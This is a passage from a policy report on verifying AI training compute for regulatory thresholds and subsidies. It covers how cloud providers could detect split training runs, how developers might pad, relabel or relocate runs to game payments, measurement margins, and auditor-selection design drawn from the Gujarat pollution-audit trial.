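- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code.
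- They identify their customers.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers won't spend much more than 18 months training a model.

The last assumption determines what counts as success. Seferis and Fist consider the method effective if it forces an evader to spend three years or more on a training run, because the frontier will have advanced by then. They don't expect it to stop a developer that is willing to train very slowly.

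Under this method, the cloud company first sorts jobs by their total number of operations, their operations per second and the rate at which their machines exchange data. A job that exceeds the limits for all three is classed as training, and one that exceeds only one or two is classed as potential training. The limit on total operations is well below the legal threshold (10^24 is suggested for a threshold of 10^26) so that it also catches the pieces of a divided run.

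For each customer, the second step adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another, and the jobs that ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

The limit on computing speed is the main obstacle for a developer who tries to evade the rules by splitting a run into consecutive jobs. Cutting a 100-day run into ten jobs of ten days reduces the operations per job but not the operations per second. To get below the speed limit, the developer has to train more slowly, and the limit is low enough that the run would take years.

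Clusters that train one model in parallel have to combine their updates. In ordinary training, each cluster would send an update about as large as the model after every batch of data. Seferis and Fist argue that this traffic would stand out even if the developer cut it a thousandfold, because a normal training run exchanges almost nothing with the outside world.

One argument is that disguising a training job fails because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations, speed and traffic that the training needs, so the job stays above the limits.

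Seferis and Fist work through scenarios on paper and did not test any of this on a cloud company's records. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. They also admit that the method fails in one case, when training needs almost no communication between the parts, though they think such training is unproven at frontier scale.

### The assumptions in 2026

Ownership of chips has become more concentrated, which supports the first assumption. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the assumption suits California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP better than the EU's of 10^25. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 33,000 H100s, which few companies can supply. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300 H100s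 over the same period, or about 600 over 18 months, which is a small part of Switzerland's Alps cluster.

The low EU threshold also causes many more false alarms. To ensure that nobody below the speed limit can finish a 10^25 FLOP run in under three years, regulators would have to set the limit at about 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 300 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. The chatbot service in the earlier accounting example ran at more than four times that speed. The limit would flag customers for their size rather than for dishonesty, and inspectors would still have to establish what each one was doing. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs. They expect few companies to be involved, which is plausible at 10^26 FLOP but not at 10^25.

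Companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, are a bigger gap because they would be reporting on themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists xAI as an owner too. These companies don't need to split their training runs, since no outside supplier sees the whole run anyway. The method fits OpenAI and Anthropic better because, as Epoch AI notes, they depend almost entirely on the large cloud companies for compute. An authority could also compare the reports it receives on such a developer with outside estimates of its total compute, which Epoch AI has published for five leading developers since September 2026. If the reports fell far short of the estimate, that would suggest a supplier had not reported.

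The method checks one customer's jobs at a time, so it has to recognise two companies with the same owner as one customer. That became harder in the United States on 11 August 2026, when the Treasury permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their real owners to the government and said it would delete what Americans had already filed (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the rule (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). Unless they win, a cloud company will have to ask customers who owns them, with no federal record to check the answers against.

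Shared reporting is the least developed part. Seferis and Fist say it is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Heim, Fist and colleagues think one cloud company could fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres. Spotting a run spread over several companies would require them to exchange commercially sensitive customer information, which could break antitrust law.

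The assumption about time holds up well for developers in a race. Frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer in less of a hurry could wait, which is easier than doing a slow secret run. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After three years, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP might need under 4 × 10^24, and the developer could train it openly below both thresholds. Only regular updates to the threshold address this problem.

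Developers have become better at training one model across several sites, but the largest models trained over the public internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) goes further than Seferis and Fist. It judges that splitting a run across cloud companies has become significantly more feasible, but leaves open whether anyone will try it.

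Honest developers also have a reason to use several sites. A single site may not be able to get enough electricity, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could instead build smaller data centres near power plants with spare capacity and run them as one cluster. An inspector who treated every multi-site run as evasion would wrongly accuse these developers. If developers declare their sites in advance, inspectors have a way to tell honest runs from evasion.

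Inspecting chips instead of accounts would avoid the need to link customers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips regularly save snapshots of their work and an inspector examines a random sample of the chips. Suppose 100 of 10,000 registered chips carry traces of an illegal run. An inspector who examines 100 chips has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one trace. If the developer uses 200 chips for half as long and each still saves a snapshot, the chance rises to 87 per cent. The paper proves that spreading a run over more chips never lowers the inspector's chance of catching it. But current chips don't save these snapshots, and the proof covers only chips the inspector knows about.

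### Splitting and padding to earn more

The literature on structuring is about avoiding duties, and little of it covers payments. The cases in this table are therefore inferences from how subsidies work, not records of fraud.

| Move | Effect on the figures | Record that would reveal it | Rule that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a project among affiliates | Each claim looks smaller, and the total payment rises | Ownership records; the same model in several claims | One cap for each model and each group of companies |
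| Padding a run with useless work | Compute too high | Saved copies of the model that stop improving | Refund part of an independent supplier's invoice |
| Presenting inference as training | Training compute too high | Traffic to users and sales records | The same rate for both |
| Moving a run to a place that pays | Local compute rises, the world total doesn't | Falling cloud bills elsewhere | A ceiling that all the paying governments share |
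| Moving compute from training to use | Training compute falls, the total may rise | Computing logs after release | Count a fixed period of use as well |

Liaoning's terms are a 30 per cent refund of up to 2 million yuan per claimant. Under a programme with those terms and no rule on affiliates, a company that spends 20 million yuan on one training run gets 2 million. If it divides the contract equally among three subsidiaries, each can submit a genuine invoice and claim 2 million, so the government pays 6 million for the same run.

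A cap for the whole group removes this gain if the office can identify the group. *California SB 53* (2025) has a usable definition of an affiliate, which is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A cap per model also helps where ownership records are poor. If the office requires each claim to name the finished model and the saved copy the job started from, three subsidiaries that train one model in turn would have to name one another's copies.

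A minimum spend encourages companies to combine contracts instead. Under Beijing's 20 million yuan minimum, two companies that each need 12 million yuan of compute get nothing from that tier. If one signs for both, the 24 million yuan contract could bring in 4.8 million yuan. The job logs would show two sets of unrelated work.

Unlike disguising a hidden training run, padding it with extra compute makes it easier to find. But an office that pays per FLOP also pays for the extra compute.

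Whether padding is profitable depends on who owns the chips. The 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example needed 17,500 megawatt-hours of electricity and chips that would cost about $14 million to rent. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.4 million. Suppose the government pays a fixed sum per FLOP that comes to $2.8 million for this much compute, or 20 per cent of the rent. A company with idle chips could make $1.4 million by running worthless calculations, while one that rented the chips would lose $11.2 million.

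Chinese vouchers avoid most of this problem by refunding only part of the rent paid to an unaffiliated supplier. Padding then loses money unless the supplier colludes or the extra rent helps the claimant reach a minimum spend. If a government also wants to support developers that own their chips, it should pay them less per FLOP than the electricity costs, which requires knowing their real electricity price.

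If a government pays developers for improving training efficiency, a developer has a reason to pad the run that will serve as its baseline. If a model needs 10 units of compute and the developer uses 12.5, training a similar model with 10 units the next year would look like a 20 per cent saving. Checkpoints from the first run might show long stretches in which the model barely improved, but ordinary failed experiments look much the same. It is safer to take the baseline from other developers' runs, or from a period before the government announced the payment.

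Reporting inference as training can raise a claim even more. In the accounting example, training took 7.2 million chip-hours and answering users took 10 million. A developer that reported both as training would claim 2.4 times as much as for training alone. The cloud company's traffic records may show text going out to users, and the developer's sales records show how much of it customers paid for. A single rate for both uses would remove the reason to relabel, but public money would then also support chatbot services that may not need it.

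### Moving a run across a border

A developer that already planned a training run can move it to wherever the subsidy is highest. The government paying the subsidy records a rise in local computing, but the world's total stays the same. Paying only for growth in a company's worldwide compute would do little to fix this, because frontier training compute is growing about fourfold a year and nearly every large developer would qualify without changing its plans. A shared ceiling on subsidies is better because it stops governments from outbidding one another.

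Two governments can also pay for the same work. If a developer does 6 units of a training run in one country and 4 in another, and both governments pay according to the model's cumulative compute, together they pay for 20 units of a 10-unit run. Each should pay only for operations on metered chips within its own territory, although the EU is right to use cumulative compute for its threshold.

A charge on compute or electricity has the opposite effect and pushes training runs to other countries. Economists who studied the first decade of the EU carbon market found little sign that manufacturers had moved their emissions abroad. This is only partly reassuring for a charge on AI, because those manufacturers received most of their allowances free, and moving a steelworks is slow and expensive. A developer that rents its chips can book its next run elsewhere and download the finished model.

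The charge might still be too small to matter. At the 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour used earlier, generating the 17,500 megawatt-hours emits about 7,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $80 a tonne, the charge is roughly $570,000, or 4 per cent of the chip rental. Differences in rental prices between countries could easily outweigh that. A developer with its own data centre can't move it but can choose where to build the next one, so relocation would probably show up first in construction plans.

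Developers gain nothing by moving training abroad if a rule applies where the model is sold. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them. The EU has also begun to put a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement. A similar charge on imported models would depend on compute and energy records from data centres abroad, and Erben and colleagues expect the Commission to have trouble obtaining those records.

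### Moving compute out of training

Developers can get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists this among four legal ways to get a more capable model with less training compute than it would otherwise take. The others are fine-tuning, reusing existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one. The paper warns that estimates of the compute saved come from experiments that were not designed to measure it.

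Moving compute from training to inference could greatly reduce the training a capability requires. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hypothetical capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass. A model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match it by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing among them. The paper also finds that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covers inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's phrase "used for training" would have to be read quite broadly to include it.

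Moving compute from training to inference lets a capable model escape the duties that apply above a training-compute threshold. If developers are paid for efficient training, the same shift earns them money and may increase total compute. Suppose a developer saves 10^25 FLOP by training a weaker model with 400 billion parameters, and compensates by having it generate ten times as many tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter per token, an answer that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes an extra 7.2 × 10^15 FLOP. The extra compute cancels the saving after 1.4 billion answers, which a service answering 100 million questions a day would reach in two weeks.

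Developers have good commercial reasons to build reasoning models, so heavy inference is not evidence of gaming. A payment scheme can avoid rewarding heavy inference by counting the compute used in training and in, say, the first year of use, and paying only after that year ends. A popular model would then look wasteful because many people used it, so the office would have to compare the compute needed for a fixed number of answers at a fixed quality. It could run that test itself, with its own questions, on a cluster where it can read the meter.

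## Writing a rule that can pay out on these measurements

A government that rewards AI developers must choose which figure to base the reward on, and that choice determines most of what its officials must check. The table compares four possible rules.

| Reward | What officials must verify | How precisely | What it tempts developers to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund per chip-hour rented | The chips ran for the claimant at a real price, and nobody else has claimed for them | Within a few per cent, which billing records allow | Inflate invoices, rent chips they don't need, present inference as training |
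| Bonus for training a model below a FLOP limit | All the compute behind the model, including any on undeclared chips | Well enough to show that the total is below the limit | Hide runs, count narrowly, train small models just to collect |
| Credit for fewer FLOP, or less energy, per unit of output | The compute or energy, the output, and a baseline | To a small fraction of the claimed saving | Inflate the output or the baseline, move compute out of training |
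| Credit per clean megawatt-hour | Metered use, and the plant's age, grid and hourly output | Hour by hour, which meters allow | Move certificates between sites, use more electricity |

The refund per chip-hour is the easiest to check, because the supplier already counts the hours to bill for them. The office should base the refund on those hours, without converting them into FLOP. Two officials could get FLOP totals 1.7 times apart from the same invoice, even if both assumed utilisation rates within Epoch AI's typical range.

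A well-audited refund can still waste money. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a company that supplies an AI model and computing to two competing firms, which fine-tune the model and sell products based on it. In this setting, compute subsidies leave consumers better off only when computing and data preparation are relatively cheap. The paper covers fine-tuning, not frontier training, but it is a reason to check what a voucher scheme achieves as well as whether the claims submitted to it are true.

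The bonus for staying below a limit requires proof that no compute was left out, which is the hardest thing to verify. A company could also train ten models with 10^23 FLOP each and claim ten bonuses, even if it never planned to cross the limit. To prevent this, the office would have to pay only for models that would otherwise have crossed the limit, and it can't know which ones those are.

A credit per clean megawatt-hour needs the tests of age, grid and hour described earlier, and it has to stay well below the cost of the electricity. Suppose a developer owns a new solar farm that produces power for $40 per megawatt-hour, and no one else will buy that power. At a $10 credit, the developer loses $30 on every megawatt-hour it wastes on idle chips. At a $60 credit, about what the American hydrogen subsidy can be worth, it gains $20 on every megawatt-hour it wastes.

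### Turning measurement error into a margin

An official who reads 9 × 10^24 FLOP from a power meter does not know that a run stayed below 10^25. In *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, the experiment on two V100 chips described earlier, the worst deception made the estimator miss 41 per cent of the computation. If no deception can do worse, the true total is at most

estimate / (1 − 0.41) = estimate / 0.59

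The reading therefore proves that a run was below 10^25 FLOP only if it is under 5.9 × 10^24.

The margin is this report's own illustrative calculation, not the experimenter's, and it rests on one small experiment with old chips. A company with more money and time might hide more than 41 per cent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also warns that energy readings set only a weak limit on an adversary's total computation. A real rule would need a margin based on a test on a large modern cluster.

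Other evidence would justify other margins. Under the European Commission's 30 per cent margin, a reported figure must be under 7.7 × 10^24 to show that a run was below 10^25. The Commission allows this much partly because developers sometimes have to estimate compute before training ends. A subsidy office pays after training, so it has less reason to allow such a wide margin.

Readings from the chips could narrow the margin further. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, estimates utilisation from two chip counters, one for the activity of the units that multiply matrices and one for clock speed. After a correction, the estimate came within 2 percentage points of the figure calculated from the model. At 35 per cent utilisation, 2 points is about 6 per cent of the total, so a reading under about 9.4 × 10^24 would be enough.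 But the match was looser across 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78, and whoever controls the host computer can forge the counter readings.

An office could publish a list of margins that shrink as the evidence improves. An honest developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP would get nothing if it supplied only a power reading, but could qualify by letting the office re-run samples of its training on a named cluster. Developers close to the limit would have a reason to provide better evidence.

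Doubt should count against the claimant when it asks for public money, because it holds the records and can choose not to apply, but against the authority when it accuses someone of lying. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate from power readings is 1.1 × 10^25, the authority can refuse the bonus but has no proof of fraud, since the basic formula in the V100 experiment was off by more than 20 per cent on many honest jobs. Developers can also make honest mistakes in their own figures. Using counters, Pedersen and colleagues found two errors in the way training software counted FLOP.

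A refund per FLOP would need a margin in the opposite direction, to allow for estimates that are too high. The V100 researcher tried only to make the estimates too low, so the experiment doesn't show how much a claimant could inflate them.

Margins deal with large errors and sliding payments with small ones. Suppose the government pays $1 million for any run below 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 1.02 × 10^25 can collect the whole sum by underreporting its compute by 3 per cent. If the government instead pays $1 million at 6 × 10^24 or less and reduces the payment evenly to zero at 10^25, the developer would get only about $26,000 for the same false report. Honest errors also matter less, because overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel over many claims.

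A slide doesn't stop a developer that can hide 41 per cent of its compute. To cover both cases, the office can base the payment on the highest total that fits the reading. A developer would then need a power reading of about 3.5 × 10^24 to receive the full sum. The slide also lets more companies claim a payment, so the office has more claims to audit. Chen and colleagues found in their simulations that notches have the advantage of producing fewer claims to audit.

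### FLOP per what?

An efficiency credit pays for a ratio, so a developer can raise its payment by reducing its compute or by inflating whatever the rule divides compute by. Bornstein and Bedi measure output in FLOP in their cap-and-trade proposal. A credit for using fewer FLOP can't use this measure, because every developer uses exactly one FLOP per FLOP. A credit for using less energy per FLOP can, but it reflects only the efficiency of the chips and the building, so a developer that pointlessly ran its whole training job twice would have the same energy per FLOP.

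Tokens are easy to count, but compute per training token doesn't measure whether the training was worthwhile. By the parameter-based estimate, that ratio depends only on the model's size, so a model with 10 billion parameters would look 40 times as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B, however badly it worked. Its developer could earn more credit by training it on the same text again.

If the rule counts the tokens that a model sends to users, the developer can raise the count by making answers longer. The developer also controls how its software splits text into tokens, and could change it to get 20 per cent more tokens from the same text. Counting characters instead would prevent this, but the developer could still make answers longer.

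The government presumably wants a capable model, and benchmark scores are closer to measuring that, but dividing scores by compute would send nearly all the money to weak models. A model that scores 50 after 10^23 FLOP of training has 56 times as many points per FLOP as one that scores 90 after 10^25.

The most sensible version of the rule would compare the compute that developers need to reach a fixed score. Developers could still train on the test questions, so the office would have to keep them secret and replace them after each test. Developers could also let the model compute for longer during the test, or have a large teacher model do most of the learning before the counted run begins. Faivre and Cen, discussing tax exemptions for models that do well on safety or fairness benchmarks, warn that companies may pass the test while changing little about the underlying risk. The rule would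 also give developers no reason to save compute on abilities that the test left out.

The office then needs a baseline to decide how much compute counts as a saving. Because a developer can pad its own earlier run, the baseline should come from other companies. Bornstein and Bedi describe two such baselines that carbon markets already use: 90 per cent of the average company's efficiency, and the performance of the top 10 per cent. Both require other developers' true figures, which most large developers no longer publish.

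Any baseline for AI also goes out of date quickly. By the estimates mentioned earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If the baseline is the 10 units needed the year before, an ordinary developer would use about 3.3 units and collect a subsidy for a 67 per cent saving it would have made anyway. Bornstein and Bedi note that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. They think the incentive to save on energy bills is too weak, but a subsidy against an old baseline would have paid Google for the whole cut.

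Measurement errors matter more here than under the other three rules, because the office pays for the difference between two estimates. Suppose the baseline is 10 units, the developer used 8, and each figure may be 10 per cent too high or too low. The baseline is then between 9 and 11 and the developer's use between 7.2 and 8.8, so the saving could be anything from 0.2 to 3.8 units. If the office pays only for the saving it can be sure of, it pays for 0.2 units, a tenth of the 2 the developer claims.

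A government that wants to encourage efficient training could offer a prize instead. It would set one task, let every entrant train on the same metered cluster with the same data, and pay whoever reached the required score with the least electricity. The entrants serve as one another's baseline, and nobody can use undeclared chips if all training starts from parameters the office chose. A public cluster can host runs of 10^22 FLOP for dozens of entrants, but a method that wins at that size might not work for a frontier model.

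### Paying on electricity or equipment instead

Electricity has one great advantage over FLOP: the utility meters it. Faivre and Cen add that tax offices have auditors and can check a filing against other records they hold on the same company. A tax on electricity would also cover companies that own their chips, whereas a tax on rented computing would give large companies a reason to build their own data centres.

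The office should accept only meter readings. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) compared ways of estimating how much power H100 servers draw during training. Estimates from the manufacturer's rated power were wrong by 27 to 37 per cent. A formula calibrated on real measurements still had an average error of 11.5 per cent.

Electricity use is a better basis for a charge than for a reward, because a payment per kilowatt-hour would reward waste. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposal to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. The training run in the earlier examples used 17,500 megawatt-hours, so the tax on it would be $910,000, or 6.5 per cent of the chip rental. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would penalise data centres on clean power and drive companies elsewhere. A credit for clean megawatt-hours could remove the penalty on clean power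 but would not stop companies from leaving.

The meter doesn't separate AI from other work. That matters a lot if the government wants to influence AI training, but not if it cares about emissions or strain on the grid, because a megawatt-hour used for video streaming has the same effect on those as one used for training.

Subsidising chip purchases would let officials check physical objects. Each chip has a serial number, a purchase invoice and often a customs record, and an inspector can visit it years later. Bornstein and Bedi put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so a 10 per cent credit on 10,000 chips would cost $30 million. The government would have to require the company to keep the chips in use for, say, five years and to repay a fifth of the credit for each year it fell short. Even then, the money would go to companies rich enough to buy chips, and the inspector would learn nothing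 about what the chips did. China's underused computing centres show the risk of paying for capacity alone.

### Who chooses the auditor

In Shanghai, the company that claims a compute voucher hires the accountant who audits the claim. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution three times a year. On paper the system had strong safeguards. No auditor could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

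Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost most of them considerably more, so the auditors probably skipped some measurements. When independent engineers measured the pollution again, their results showed that 29 per cent of audit reports had falsely placed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it.

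The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Under this system, each plant's auditor was chosen at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year, the fee instead varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

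Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the result to AI audits, attributes it to the central fund. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned by lottery.

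A subsidy office could copy most of this system. It would choose the auditor from an accredited list, pay the auditor a fixed fee and have a second team check a fifth of the audits. If an audit cost $50,000 and a repeat check cost the same, auditing would cost an average of $60,000 per claim, or 6 per cent of a $1 million subsidy.

Repeat checks are harder for AI because a training run may be over ten days after the auditor's visit, when a factory would still be running. The second team would have to install its own meter during the run, or re-run samples of the training from saved copies of the model.

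Few people can audit a training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors. It recommends public registers of such conflicts and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also notes that other fields limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. If only three or four firms were qualified, choosing among them by lot would achieve little, because each would expect to audit the same developers again. *Outsider Oversight* points out that replacing auditors regularly also means losing what they have learned about the company.

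### What the other safeguards cost

Paying after the audit protects public money, but it is hardest on the small firms that many subsidies are meant to help. A start-up that borrows at 12 per cent and waits a year for a $1 million refund pays $120,000 in interest. The office could pay 70 per cent once it has checked the invoices and the rest after the audit. Under Bornstein and Bedi's deposit scheme, the developer pays first, so the office never has to recover anything. They cite Michigan's bottle deposits, where people returned 95 per cent of bottles after a year. A refund for efficient training is harder to calculate than one for bottles, which a shop can simply count, because it needs a baseline.

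Random inspections work only if the inspectors look closely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly included dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, placed where inspectors expected the real ones. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on as well as read their labels. Such visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk cases. A subsidy office should still visit a few claimants at random, so that no one can rule out a visit by appearing low-risk.

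Under the audit inequality, clawback needs a fine on top of repayment. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a subsidy law copied this and the office imposed a €15 million fine for a false claim of €1 million, lying would become unprofitable once the chance of getting caught rose above about 6 per cent. A fine that large would also frighten honest applicants, because compute figures are uncertain. The law could waive the fine for companies that correct their own figures before an audit begins. To recover money from a company with few assets, the office could hold back part of the payment for two years.

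Offices can enforce group-wide totals and caps on combined subsidies only if they can see one another's payments. A shared register listing each paid claim by model, invoice number and parent company would be cheap to run. It would not show when a developer had split work among several cloud companies, because detecting that requires the companies to pool their records.

Publishing the claims would let rivals, researchers and the developer's own staff look for errors. Each entry could give the model's name, the chip-hours, the metered electricity and the sum paid. Developers will object that competitors could learn how they train, so the office can publish the figures a year late, when they are less useful. It should not let the developer edit the audit report or require readers to sign a confidentiality agreement, two practices that *Outsider Oversight* says can compromise voluntary AI audits.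 A developer that finds these terms too intrusive can train without the subsidy.
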